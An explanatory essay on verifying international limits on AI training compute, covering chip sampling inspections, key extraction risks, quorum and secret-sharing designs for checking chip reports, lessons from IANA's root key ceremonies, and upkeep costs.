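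Whether 63 per cent is enough depends on how many altered chips a cheater needs. The table uses the H100's peak rate and a forbidden run of 10^25 operations.

| Altered chips | Time needed for the run | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 1,000 | 116 days | 63% |
| 3,000 | 39 days | 95% |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 99.995% |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | Virtually certain |

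Sampling therefore works well against a state that wants to train quickly, but a patient state with 1,000 altered chips has more than a one-in-three chance of escaping detection. Tripling the sample to about 30,000 of the ten million chips would raise the chance of catching that state to 95 per cent. Framing a rival also takes many chips, since nobody would believe a report that a chip had exceeded its peak rate.

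The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they miss half of them, the 63 per cent falls to 39. The best current method is to shave the chip away layer by layer under an electron microscope. Flashbots says this can reveal even changes to the chemical treatment of transistors, but it destroys the chip, so no chip in service has been inspected this way. Infrared light can pass through the silicon of an intact chip, but it shows only where transistors are missing from the lowest layer. It also requires the back of the chip to be exposed, which rules out some of the coatings and wire meshes that protect against tampering.

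Inspectors also need a trustworthy reference layout, because comparing chips with one another won't reveal a hidden circuit that all of them contain. Chip factories rarely let customers publish the final layout, because it reveals details of the manufacturing process. The most advanced process with open design files that Flashbots mentions has 130-nanometre features, several generations behind those used for AI chips. The states could put the key in a small separate chip made with an older process. That chip would be easier to inspect, but also easier for a host state to probe, and its connection to the AI chip would need protection.

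### A copied key leaves nothing to find

Sampling chips can reveal a changed circuit, but not whether someone copied the key from a chip with a genuine design. Researchers with physical access have also extracted attestation keys from commercial processors after they left the factory, although Intel (2024) responded to one claim by saying that the systems lacked current protections and were not configured as it recommends.

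A host state always has physical access to its chips. If C extracts the keys from a cluster on its territory, it can run a forbidden training job and send valid reports that the chips were idle. Shares, joint modules and MPC can't prevent this, because C took the keys from the chips and not from the custodians. Separate keys and signatures don't prevent it either.

Regular reports may help. Flashbots notes that some extraction methods take several hours and probably destroy the chip, so they would leave a gap in hourly reports. C could blame a power cut, but thousands of gaps followed by a full recovery would be harder to explain. Reports don't help if C extracts the keys before the states register the chips, or has a method that works while the chips are running.

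The designs differ in how much damage a leak during provisioning causes. With a joint MAC key, anyone who copies the whole key can fool every state about that chip. With separate keys, each state can load its own key with its own equipment, and a thief who copies only K_A can fool only A. That makes separate keys the easiest shared-key design to provision among rivals, although a doctored chip could still leak all three keys.

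A stolen signing key is more damaging than a stolen MAC key in one respect, because its forgeries also convince outsiders. The states could reduce this risk by having the chip hash its own random number together with a secret contribution from each state, then derive its private key from the result. Rigging the noise source would then not be enough by itself to predict the key. However, the states would have no equivalent of the test tag to check that the chip used their contributions, because a public key generated without them would look just as random.

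The states could use random selection to catch this. The following is a suggestion for chip reports, not a published protocol:

1. Each chip receives the contributions and publishes its public key.
2. The states draw some chips at random. Those chips reveal their own random numbers, and the states reveal their contributions for them.
3. Everyone recomputes the public keys. If a chip ignored a contribution, it can't produce a random number that fits.
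4. The states scrap the chips they have opened. The rest permanently disable the command that reveals the random number.

This check doesn't require a microscope, and the same sampling formula applies. It shows that a chip used the contributions, but it does not rule out a hidden way for the chip to leak the resulting key.

### Let rivals try to cheat

The best test of whether provisioning can work would be to have rivals try to defeat it. Aarne and Petrie recommend regular authorised attacks on the production process, with intelligence agencies among the attackers and rewards for success. To apply this to chip reports, the states could make a pilot batch under the full procedure and draw chips from it at random. They would choose a new message for each chip and challenge the attackers to produce a valid tag or signature without help from the chip or a quorum. If the attackers succeeded even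 once, by any method, the procedure would have failed.

A report that testers couldn't break the chip would prove less than a successful break, because an agency that found a way to copy keys might keep it secret. Flashbots suggests bounties that rise over time. These could tempt private researchers but would do little to sway a government that wanted to cheat on a treaty.

The states could get better evidence by measuring how well their inspectors detect altered chips. Each state would secretly alter some chips in the pilot batch and publish a hash of the list. After the inspection, it would reveal the list so that all the states could count how many of its altered chips the others had found. Flashbots proposes a similar test to catch lazy inspectors. The measured detection rate would replace the sampling formula's assumption that inspectors recognise every altered chip. If the rate were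 low, the states should sample more chips or abandon the procedure. A high rate would be more persuasive if the states had used their best methods of altering chips, but each has a reason to save those for real use. Nobody appears to have published such a trial with AI chips.

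## Which states must agree, and what one state can block

The states need a rule for which custodians must take part in a check. With shares, paired seeds or MPC, that rule also determines which groups of states could forge a report, because the members of any quorum together hold enough pieces to compute a correct tag, even for a report the chip never sent.

### Harder to forge, easier to block

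If any k of n states form a quorum, it takes k states to forge a report and n − k + 1 to stop all checking, since fewer than k states then remain. Raising the quorum by one therefore means that forging takes one more state and blocking takes one fewer. With five custodians and a quorum of two, it takes two states to forge and four to block, and a quorum of four reverses those numbers.

Two custodians therefore can't protect themselves against both forgery and blocking. The number of states needed to forge and the number needed to block add up to three, so one state alone can do one or the other. Three custodians can withstand one cheat attempting either, and five can withstand two. In general, withstanding t cheats takes at least 2t + 1 custodians, whatever the rule for which states must agree. Whichever t of the n custodians cheat, they must not be able to form a quorum, but the remaining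 n − t must, so n − t has to be larger than t.

A rule can also depend on which states take part. For example, rival blocs might each insist on having a member in every quorum. To compare such a rule with the others, we can add a fourth state, D, with A and B in one bloc and C and D in the other.

| Rule | Who can forge together | Who can stop all checking |
|---|---|---|
| Two of two (A and B) | Both states | Either state alone |
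| Two of three (A, B and C) | Any two states | Any two states |
| One from each bloc (A or B, with C or D) | Any two states from opposite blocs | Both members of either bloc |

Under the two-of-two rule, A and B could forge reports only by conspiring with each other, so they could deceive outsiders but not one another. However, either can end all checking by unplugging a server. The bloc rule works the same way, but with a spare member on each side. If C's server breaks down, D can stand in, but if C and D both refuse to cooperate, checking stops. Spare members also create more ways to forge reports. With five members in each bloc, any of 25 pairs could do it, so one disloyal member on each side is enough.

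### How an allied pair defeats two of three

Two of three looks like the best rule in the table for three states that distrust one another equally. It fails if two of them are allies. Suppose A wants to hide a forbidden training run from C, and B is willing to help:

1. A's chips train at full speed and send out truthful reports, which A holds back.
2. A and B pool their pieces and compute correct tags for false reports that the chips were idle.
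3. A submits the false reports before the hour's deadline.
4. C asks B for help with the check. B answers honestly, the tags are correct, and C accepts the reports.

A 28-hour run on 100,000 chips would require 2.8 million false reports. An ordinary computer could produce them in minutes, and C would have no sign that anything was wrong.

A and B would find it harder to frame C. C's chips also send their own reports, so the log would show two reports from one chip for the same hour, both with correct tags. That would reveal cheating, but A and B could still claim that C had doctored the chip, and the tags couldn't show whether that was true.

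A and B could become allies after they sign the agreement, since a chip may keep its key for years and governments change in that time. A could also form a quorum without B's consent if its spies copied B's pieces. Under the bloc rule, A gains nothing by conspiring with B or stealing from it, because A must get its missing piece from C or D.

### Writing a bloc rule into the shares

Shamir's scheme depends on how many shares are combined, not who holds them, so it can't produce the bloc rule, even if some states get extra shares. Suppose a check needs T shares. A and C must be able to check together, and so must B and D, which means the four states need at least 2T shares between them. But A and B together must hold fewer than T, and so must C and D, so the total must also be less than 2T, which is impossible.

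Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, proved the same for a different rule, in which either A and B together or C and D together can recover the secret. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki had already shown in 1987 how to share a secret under any rule in which a group that can recover it still can when more members join. In the worst case, the number of shares each party holds roughly doubles with every party added.

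Benaloh and Leichter found a simpler way, which is to write the rule with "and" and "or" and apply one step for each. For "and", the dealer splits the number into two random parts that add up to it. For "or", the dealer gives both sides the same number. The bloc rule is (A or B) and (C or D). With a key of 42 and arithmetic modulo 101, it works like this:

1. For the "and", the dealer picks 60 at random. The other part is 42 − 60 = −18, which is 83 modulo 101.
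2. For the first "or", A and B both receive 60.
3. For the second "or", C and D both receive 83.
4. To recover the key, B and C add 60 and 83 to get 143, which leaves 42.

A and B together just have the number 60 twice, and all 101 keys remain possible.

The steps can be nested, and Benaloh and Leichter also allow a threshold scheme such as Shamir's at any point. If the states wanted to require agreement from any two of three blocs, the dealer would split the key into three shares and give each member its bloc's share. No bloc could then forge or block a verification alone. This rule needs a third bloc that is independent of the other two, which is hard to confirm. Crypto AG's customers thought they were buying cipher machines from a neutral Swiss company, but the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it.

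Rebuilding the key would expose it, so checking chip reports requires a scheme that keeps the key's parts separate. The paired seeds adapt easily to this, although nobody appears to have published this arrangement. A and B hold one seed, C and D hold another, and the chip's tag for a report m is F(K_AB, m) ⊕ F(K_CD, m). To check the tag, A computes the first output and asks C or D for the second. The chip computes two tags instead of three, and the states still log every report before they check it.

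MPC fits the bloc rule less well. A and B would hold one share of every secret bit and C and D the other, so the blocs would need oblivious transfers, just as two states would.

### Protection against conspiracy is also a veto

State C is safe from a conspiracy of all the other custodians only if they can't form a quorum without it. Every quorum then includes C, so C can stop any check by refusing to take part. No cryptographic scheme can give a state this protection without also giving it a veto.

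Supporters of a veto can argue that no major power would sign without one. A state might lose its chips or face sanctions because of a false report, and if its rivals could outvote it, it would have to rely on their honesty. Opponents can argue that a state breaking the agreement has the strongest reason to use a veto, and that it would need to block checks for only about a day to complete a large run.

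Aarne and Petrie analysed a similar choice, but about who may change the rules that AI chips enforce rather than who checks reports. In their basic design, a small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, must all sign any new firmware. Each approver can therefore veto a change, which stops the others from writing rules that target it. But new safety rules can go only as far as the approver most tolerant of risk will accept.

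The alternative is to require only k of n votes. A state then needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change by itself. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.) A majority facing fewer opposing votes than that could, for instance, slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for enough votes to prevent this, which would in effect make their approval mandatory.

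They also propose that permissions expire. Each firmware version would work for a limited time, perhaps three months, after which the chip would lock down unless its owner had installed a new version. Expiry stops owners from keeping old rules, but it also makes a veto more dangerous. A state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign updates and so disable everyone else's chips.

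To keep any one state from having a veto, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the current version. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If it takes a majority of three approvers, two can refuse together and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should need the consent of every major power.

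If a state blocks a check of chip reports, the chips keep running and nobody knows what they are doing, whereas blocking a firmware update leaves the old rules in place or eventually stops the chips. Expiring permissions could reverse this by letting a chip run at full speed only while its reports pass. A three-month permission would be far too long, because 100,000 chips could complete more than 75 forbidden runs in that time. But if A could veto checks on C's chips, it could then shut those chips down by refusing to help.

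### A different rule for each host

Since every chip has its own key, the states could use a different quorum for the chips in each host state. Nobody appears to have published this idea.

For chips in C, the agreement could require A and B to agree and leave C out. C could not forge or block checks on its own chips, but A and B together could frame it. The agreement could instead require C and either A or B to agree. Nobody could then frame C without its help, but C could block the checks.

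The second rule is more attractive if the agreement counts a host's refusal as a failed check. C would keep its protection against false accusations but gain little by staying silent. However, if A cut the cable between them, C would have to show that its silence was accidental. A grace period would help with real breakdowns, but it would have to be shorter than a forbidden run. A and C could still conspire against B, because together they form a quorum.

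### What states have done when monitoring became inconvenient

In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia now stopped regular data exchanges too. It promised to stay within the treaty's main limits, but the United States lost much of its ability to check. Moscow gave Western support for Ukraine as a reason, so a dispute over a separate issue was enough to end cooperation on verification.

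A less open case came in August 2019, when an explosion during a rocket-engine test in northern Russia raised radiation levels nearby. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network includes stations that detect radioactive particles, which their host countries operate, according to The Fiji Times. The two Russian stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, were the first to stop sending data. Two more, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on August 13, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

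Russia blamed network problems, an explanation that Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) called vague. Russia had seven such stations, according to Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019). If each were out of action five per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, at least four would be down together only about 0.02 per cent of the time. That calculation would not apply if a shared network had failed, so the excuse was hard to disprove. A similar excuse would be even harder to disprove for AI chips, since one broken connection could cut off a whole cluster.

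Anne Pellegrino, an arms-control researcher, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording while Russia withheld the results. At least one station was transmitting again by August 20 (The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019)). Asked about the gap, the Kremlin's spokesman said he was confident the responsible agencies had done their job, but he had no precise information about the transmissions (The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019)).

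The explosion was not a nuclear test, so Russia may have wanted to protect a weapons secret rather than hide a breach of the test ban. A treaty on AI chips would face the same ambiguity. A host might stop reports because it was breaking the limits, or because the reports revealed something about a military project that the limits allowed.

In both cases, Russia withheld information from its own territory, which no arrangement of keys can prevent. The cases are still a reason not to give a state a second way to stop verification, by refusing to help check reports that have already arrived. They are weaker evidence about how often a custodian would refuse, since neither treaty split keys this way.

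Refusing to help with a check leaves more evidence than cutting off reports. The other states still have the tagged reports in their logs and can check them if the custodian later cooperates, but the training run may have ended by then.

### When a custodian leaves

Separate keys require no quorum, so one state's departure hardly affects the others. If B leaves, A and C can still check each other's chips, and B can't use its old keys to deceive either of them. A departure has equally little effect if the states use signatures instead.

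If B leaves a two-of-two arrangement, all checking ends. A and C can continue under a two-of-three arrangement, but each then needs the other for every check, so either can block one. B also keeps its key pieces, so it could conspire with C to forge reports that A will accept, even though B no longer has any duties under the agreement. A and C would have to make B's pieces useless before they could rely on the joint key again.

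If the quorum broke down, A would lose the least with a chip that sends both separate tags and a joint tag. It would lose the joint verdict but could still check t_A alone.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The governments most likely to need such an arrangement have only begun to talk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Before they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

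In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By late November, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

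The United States and China still compete over chips. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including rented ones in overseas data centres. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. An agreement would therefore have to cover chips designed and made by both sides.

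The talks are also between two governments, which can't share a key without either giving each other a veto or letting one of them forge. To avoid that choice, they would need a third custodian that each trusts not to side with the other. They would also need an arrangement that outlasts a change of leaders. An earlier AI dialogue, which began in Geneva in 2024, did not survive the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

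None of these accounts of the talks mentions chip reports or joint custody of keys, and it is unclear whether any government has proposed either elsewhere.

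## What it takes to keep a shared key working

An agreement on AI chips could outlast several generations of the chips. Even if no custodian cheats or withdraws, staff will retire, machines will wear out and people will lose things. The best public record of how to keep a jointly guarded key working for years comes from the internet's root signing key, which IANA, the body that maintains the internet's central registries, has operated since 2010.

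### How IANA guards the root key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect its answers, and each signing key is verified with another key, in a chain that ends at the root key. Someone who stole the root key could make false addresses look genuine. IANA uses the root key only to sign a short list of working keys, which sign the top level of the system.

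The private key is kept inside HSMs at two sites, in California and Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires outsiders' help both to use the key and to restore it from backup. To activate an HSM, staff need smart cards from three of seven "crypto officers". Another seven people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and rebuilding that key takes five shares. Nobody in either group may be affiliated with ICANN (IANA's parent organisation), PTI (the ICANN affiliate that does IANA's work) or Verisign, which maintains the root zone.

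The cards stay at the sites in safe-deposit boxes, and the officers take the metal keys home. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the policy, so security depends on the boxes and the building. Registro.br's *DNSSEC root sign* lists motion and seismic sensors, iris scanners and a rule that at least two people must be present.

IANA holds a signing ceremony about four times a year. According to *DNSSEC Information*, it planned to use the 62nd ceremony, in August 2026, to sign the working keys for the last quarter of the year and destroy two HSMs. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) places that ceremony in El Segundo, California. IANA publishes the scripts, logs and photographs, and an outside firm audits the controls. Much of this effort goes into persuading onlookers, and PTI (2024) lists community confidence as a purpose of the ceremonies.

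Between ceremonies, IANA has to keep track of the share holders and the backup keys. Once a year, each share holder must prove that they still have their share. Each site keeps two backup copies of the signing key in sealed, numbered bags. If staff lose track of a backup while carrying a new key between sites, they must treat that key as compromised and never put it into use.

ICANN does not appear to publish a separate cost for the root key. ICANN's *Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) FY26 Q3 Management Financials (Unaudited)* (2026) lists rent for the key sites, technical audits and replacement of the facilities among PTI's expenses. An IANA presentation put PTI's budget for the 2018 financial year at $9.6 million, which also covered all its other registry work.

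### When the card holders could not travel

The pandemic temporarily forced IANA to hold ceremonies with remote attendance only, according to ICANN. In April 2020, IANA added a scenario to its emergency plans for long periods when staff or buildings might be unavailable. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) describes the remedy, which is to make extra signatures at the next ceremony and lock them away until they are needed. A root signature normally lasts at most 21 days, so a few months' supply consists of a small number of signatures with consecutive dates.

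If the crypto officers can't attend, IANA first looks for another date. If there is time, the officers can send their metal keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. Otherwise IANA's staff film themselves drilling open the safe-deposit boxes. IANA can therefore use the key without any of the officers in an emergency, so the three-of-seven rule ultimately depends on IANA's good behaviour. This emergency access is sensible for a service that the whole internet relies on, and the film would expose an unjustified break-in.

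Rival governments could not accept an operator able to drill open the safes that hold their cards. If state A ran the building, B and C would have to assume that A might one day declare an emergency and open their safes. The states could avoid this by keeping their cards in their own capitals, but then the module could not restart if two states failed to send someone.

The three governments could not copy IANA's 2020 remedy of signing in advance. IANA can sign next quarter's list today because it already knows the contents, but a quorum can't check a chip report before the chip produces it. A lockdown would therefore disrupt a joint module at a neutral site most, because officials from all three states keep watch there. Paired seeds and MPC run on servers in each capital, so each state could continue with its own staff.

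The workload is also much larger. The root key makes a few signatures each quarter, with people watching, whereas ten million chips would need about 22 billion checks in the same period. People could supervise the start-up, software changes and enrolment of new chips, but the checks would have to run unattended.

### Two key changes in sixteen years

ICANN originally planned to replace the root key every three years, and APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives its nominal lifetime as five, but each of the first two keys lasted about eight years. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) explains that the first change was postponed from October 2017 to October 2018 because of confusing signals from the servers that would have to trust the new key. The pandemic and a change of hardware security modules (HSMs) delayed the second change.

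The new HSMs required a new root key, which IANA published in July 2024. The key appeared in the root zone in January 2025. Many of the servers that look up names for users automatically trust a new key after detecting it there for 30 days, signed by the old key. By July 2026, more than 95 per cent of the lookup servers that report their status had adopted the new key.

IANA made the switch on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of problems with some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated failures. One administrator reported stranded e-mail on servers with older versions of Ubuntu, and the owner of an ASUS router reported that its firmware included only the old key. IANA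 plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, two and a half years after it published the new one.

Replacing MAC keys would be much harder for the states than replacing the root key is for IANA. IANA can post the public half of its new key on a website, but the states would have to secretly deliver a different key to each of the ten million chips. They should therefore make sure that changing HSMs never forces them to change the chip keys. The joint module described earlier keeps the chip keys in an encrypted file outside the module, so a new model can replace it if the new model can read the file and accept the old cards.

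Signature methods also need to be replaced occasionally. According to Domain Brief, ICANN plans to generate an elliptic-curve root key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029. It made that plan before the December warnings, which now make elliptic curves look like an odd choice.

### One lost key and a void election

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, could not count the votes in its election. It used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the secret needed to decrypt the result, and the rules required all three parts. Two trustees supplied theirs, but the third had irretrievably lost a private key, which IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

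The association voided the election and ran it again from November 21 to December 20. It also replaced one trustee, promised written instructions for all three, and decided to let any two of them decrypt the result in future. This change is meant to keep one mistake from destroying the result, but it also lets two trustees conspire to read individual votes, which the old rule prevented.

If each custodian has a one per cent chance of losing its share in a given year, a rule that requires all three shares has about a three per cent chance of failing that year. A rule that requires any two has about a 0.03 per cent chance, provided that the states replace a lost share promptly.

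If a lost share left the chip keys unusable, the states would have to put new keys into every chip. They could never check the tags on the reports they had not yet examined, and they could not rerun the training behind those reports the way voters can repeat a vote.

Helios needs the trustees' keys only at the count, so a loss can go unnoticed until then. Joint chip keys would be in use every hour, which would reveal a missing share almost at once, but the loss of a backup share could still go unnoticed. IANA's yearly inventory takes little effort and can catch such losses, and its HSMs are a second safeguard. If three of the seven share holders lost their shares, the remaining four could not rebuild the backup key, but a working HSM would still contain it.

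### Change the shares but keep the key

Under a two-of-three rule, a spy can also rebuild the key by copying A's share this year and B's share four years later. In 1995, Amir Herzberg and three colleagues published a remedy called proactive secret sharing, in which the custodians regularly replace all their shares with new ones that encode the same key.

In the earlier example, the line 42 + 17x (modulo 101) hides the key 42, and A, B and C hold the shares 59, 76 and 93.

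1. Each state picks a random line that is zero at x = 0. A picks 5x, B picks 20x and C picks 40x.
2. Each state privately tells every other state the height of its line at that state's position. A, at x = 1, ends up with 5, 20 and 40. B, at x = 2, has 10, 40 and 80. C, at x = 3, has 15, 60 and 120.
3. Each state adds its three numbers to its old share. A gets 59 + 65 = 124, which leaves 23. B gets 76 + 130 = 206, which leaves 4. C gets 93 + 195 = 288, which leaves 86.
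4. Each state erases its old share and the numbers it used in the renewal.

A and B can still find the key, since 2 × 23 − 4 = 42. The new line, 42 + 82x, is steeper but crosses the vertical axis at the same height because all three added lines are zero there. The chip still uses 42, so it doesn't need to be updated.

Suppose a spy copies A's old share, 59, and later B's new share, 4. Combining them gives 2 × 59 − 4 = 114, which leaves 13 after dividing by 101. The spy learns nothing about the key from this result without knowing how much the slope changed between the two thefts.

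Suppose spies have a one per cent chance each month of copying any given state's shares. Without renewal, they have a 43 per cent chance of getting shares from at least two of the three states over five years. With monthly renewal, they need two thefts in the same month, and the chance falls to 1.8 per cent. These figures assume that the thefts are independent and that each intruder is gone before the next renewal. A spy who stays inside A's server can copy each new share as it arrives.

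A dishonest state could also use a renewal to ruin the key. If B used the line 3 + 20x, the shared key would become 45 and every genuine report would fail verification. Herzberg and colleagues' method detects this by making each state commit publicly to its line, but a large quantum computer could break those commitments.

The three-state MPC layout allows a simpler version, adapted here for chip reports. Each key is the exclusive-or of three pieces, and two states hold each piece. The states jointly generate three random strings that cancel out when combined. They add a different string to each piece, which leaves the key unchanged, and then erase the strings. The two holders of each piece then compare hashes to confirm that they made the same change. The states can generate the strings for every key from one short random seed, so renewing ten million keys takes almost no communication.

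Paired seeds can't be renewed this way. Each chip separately stores the three keys derived from the seeds, so changing a seed requires a change in every chip. This is a serious drawback, because a thief could spend years collecting the seeds of two states.

### When a custodian joins or leaves

To add a fourth custodian, D, the existing states have to compute a new share without revealing their own. On the line 42 + 82x, the value at x = 4 is 370, which leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 101, so D's share is 67. Three times B's share minus twice A's gives the same result modulo 101.

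1. A and B secretly agree on a random number, say 60.
2. A computes −2 × 23 + 60 = 14 and sends the result to D.
3. B computes 3 × 4 − 60 = −48, which is 53 modulo 101, and sends that to D.
4. D adds 14 and 53 to get 67.

D learns neither A's share nor B's, because the 60 hides both. The same procedure can restore a share that a state has lost. However, any two of the four states can now use the key, so six pairs could conspire instead of three. The states can raise the quorum to three by renewing the shares with random parabolas instead of lines.

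If B leaves, A and C can renew their shares without it. B still has its old share, 4, but can't combine it with either of the new ones. If C secretly kept its own old share, 86, then B and C together hold two points on the old line, which has a slope of 86 − 4 = 82. Going back two steps from B's point gives 4 − 164 = −160, which is 42 modulo 101. This is the key, and it still works because the chip's key never changed.

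Custodians can't prove that they have erased every copy of an old share, so renewing the shares protects against thieves but not against custodians who plan to conspire. Raising the quorum has the same weakness, since any two states that kept their old shares can ignore the new rule. After a hostile departure, A can be sure of the joint key only if the chips get a new one.

Replacing the keys by hand would be slow but possible. If a crew could load 120 chips an hour, as the Clipper equipment did, 100 crews working around the clock would take five weeks. If the chips also hold a separate key for each state, the joint key could be replaced faster over the network, though nobody appears to have published this method. A and C would each send the chip a new random piece, encrypted under a key shared only by the chip and the sender, and the chip would combine the pieces into a new joint key. B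 could record all the traffic but could not read it.

### What has to work every hour

A joint verdict depends on links between the capitals, so reports pile up during an outage. If the states' MPC servers can check 3,000 reports a second and 2,800 arrive, they would need nearly six days to catch up after a ten-hour outage. A large cluster could finish several forbidden runs in that time. Doubling the servers would cut the catch-up time to under nine hours. With separate keys or signatures, a broken link between A and B delays only the comparison of their results.

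Backups make share renewal harder. Each state needs a copy of its current shares in case its server fails, but a thief could use old copies to collect two shares from the same period. Each renewal therefore has to include the backups. In three-state MPC, each state has to replace about 640 megabytes every time and destroy the old disks or tapes.

The hourly deadlines in several designs require the states to agree on the time. Government servers can easily do this with their own atomic clocks. The chips' clocks are less reliable, since an ordinary quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts by about ten minutes a year. The states should date each report by when it arrives, and use the chip's running number to put its reports in order.

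At 200 bytes a report plus a 16-byte tag, each state would store about 19 terabytes of logs a year, which is affordable. Each state has to keep its logs for as long as another state might reopen a dispute, along with records of which software version and which shares were in use.

Software changes need more coordination. Each state should write its own server software so that one hidden flaw can't expose everyone's shares, but all three versions have to follow the same protocol. If B installs an update that is incompatible with A's server, checking stops, just as it would if B refused to help. The states would need to test each change together on old reports and keep the previous version ready.

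They also need rules for faults that look like cheating. If one chip in a hundred breaks each year, about 270 chips will stop responding every day from faults alone. Treating each one as a violation would overwhelm the inspectors. A workable rule might give the host a month to repair or hand over a broken chip, and require an immediate inspection only if 500 chips stopped responding at one site. At the H100's peak rate, a forbidden run on 500 chips would take more than seven months.

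The largest ongoing job would be enrolling new chips. If chips last five years, keeping ten million in service means enrolling two million a year, or about 230 an hour. Two devices as fast as Clipper's could barely keep up, with staff from every custodian state present day and night. The states would also have to remove retired chips from the list and confirm that they were destroyed. Otherwise a host could declare a cluster scrapped and keep using it.

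### What the upkeep costs

In 1994 the US agency NIST estimated that Clipper's escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and about $16 million a year to run (roughly $35 million a year in today's money). The running cost would have been more than $900 a year for each of the 17,000 chips in escrow that March, but only $1.60 per chip if there had been ten million. Most of the money goes on people and secure buildings, which don't grow in proportion to the number of keys.

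The table compares the five designs on that basis. The staff numbers are rough estimates for the ten-million-chip example, not published figures. They are based on five people covering each post day and night. Every design needs two posts per state for enrolment and one for servers. Separate keys need one more to guard the secrets, while paired seeds and MPC need two more to guard the secrets and coordinate with other states. A joint module needs four more to watch two neutral sites.

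| Design | Secrets each state guards | What a check needs | When a custodian leaves | Staff per state (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, as paired seeds | Two seeds, 64 bytes | One other state, shared logs and deadlines | New keys in every chip | 25 |
| Joint module at two sites | One smart card | One working site and its guards | Collect the card and re-encrypt the key file | 35 |
| Three-state MPC | Two pieces of every key, 640 MB | All three servers, or a two-state fallback | Renew the pieces, and replace the chip keys if a conspiracy is possible | 25 |
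| Separate keys | One master key, 32 bytes | The state's own server | Nothing | 20 |
| Signatures | None for checking, one key to sign the chip list | The state's own server | Sign the list without it | 15 |

At $200,000 a person, staffing would cost the three states together $9 million a year for signatures or $21 million for a joint module. Hardware, buildings and inspections would add to both. Ten million chips at $25,000 each would cost $250 billion, and the joint module's staff would add less than a hundredth of one per cent to that each year. Governments that could afford the chips could therefore afford any of these designs. They would have more trouble finding rivals willing to keep staff on call every night for ten years in case a server stops.
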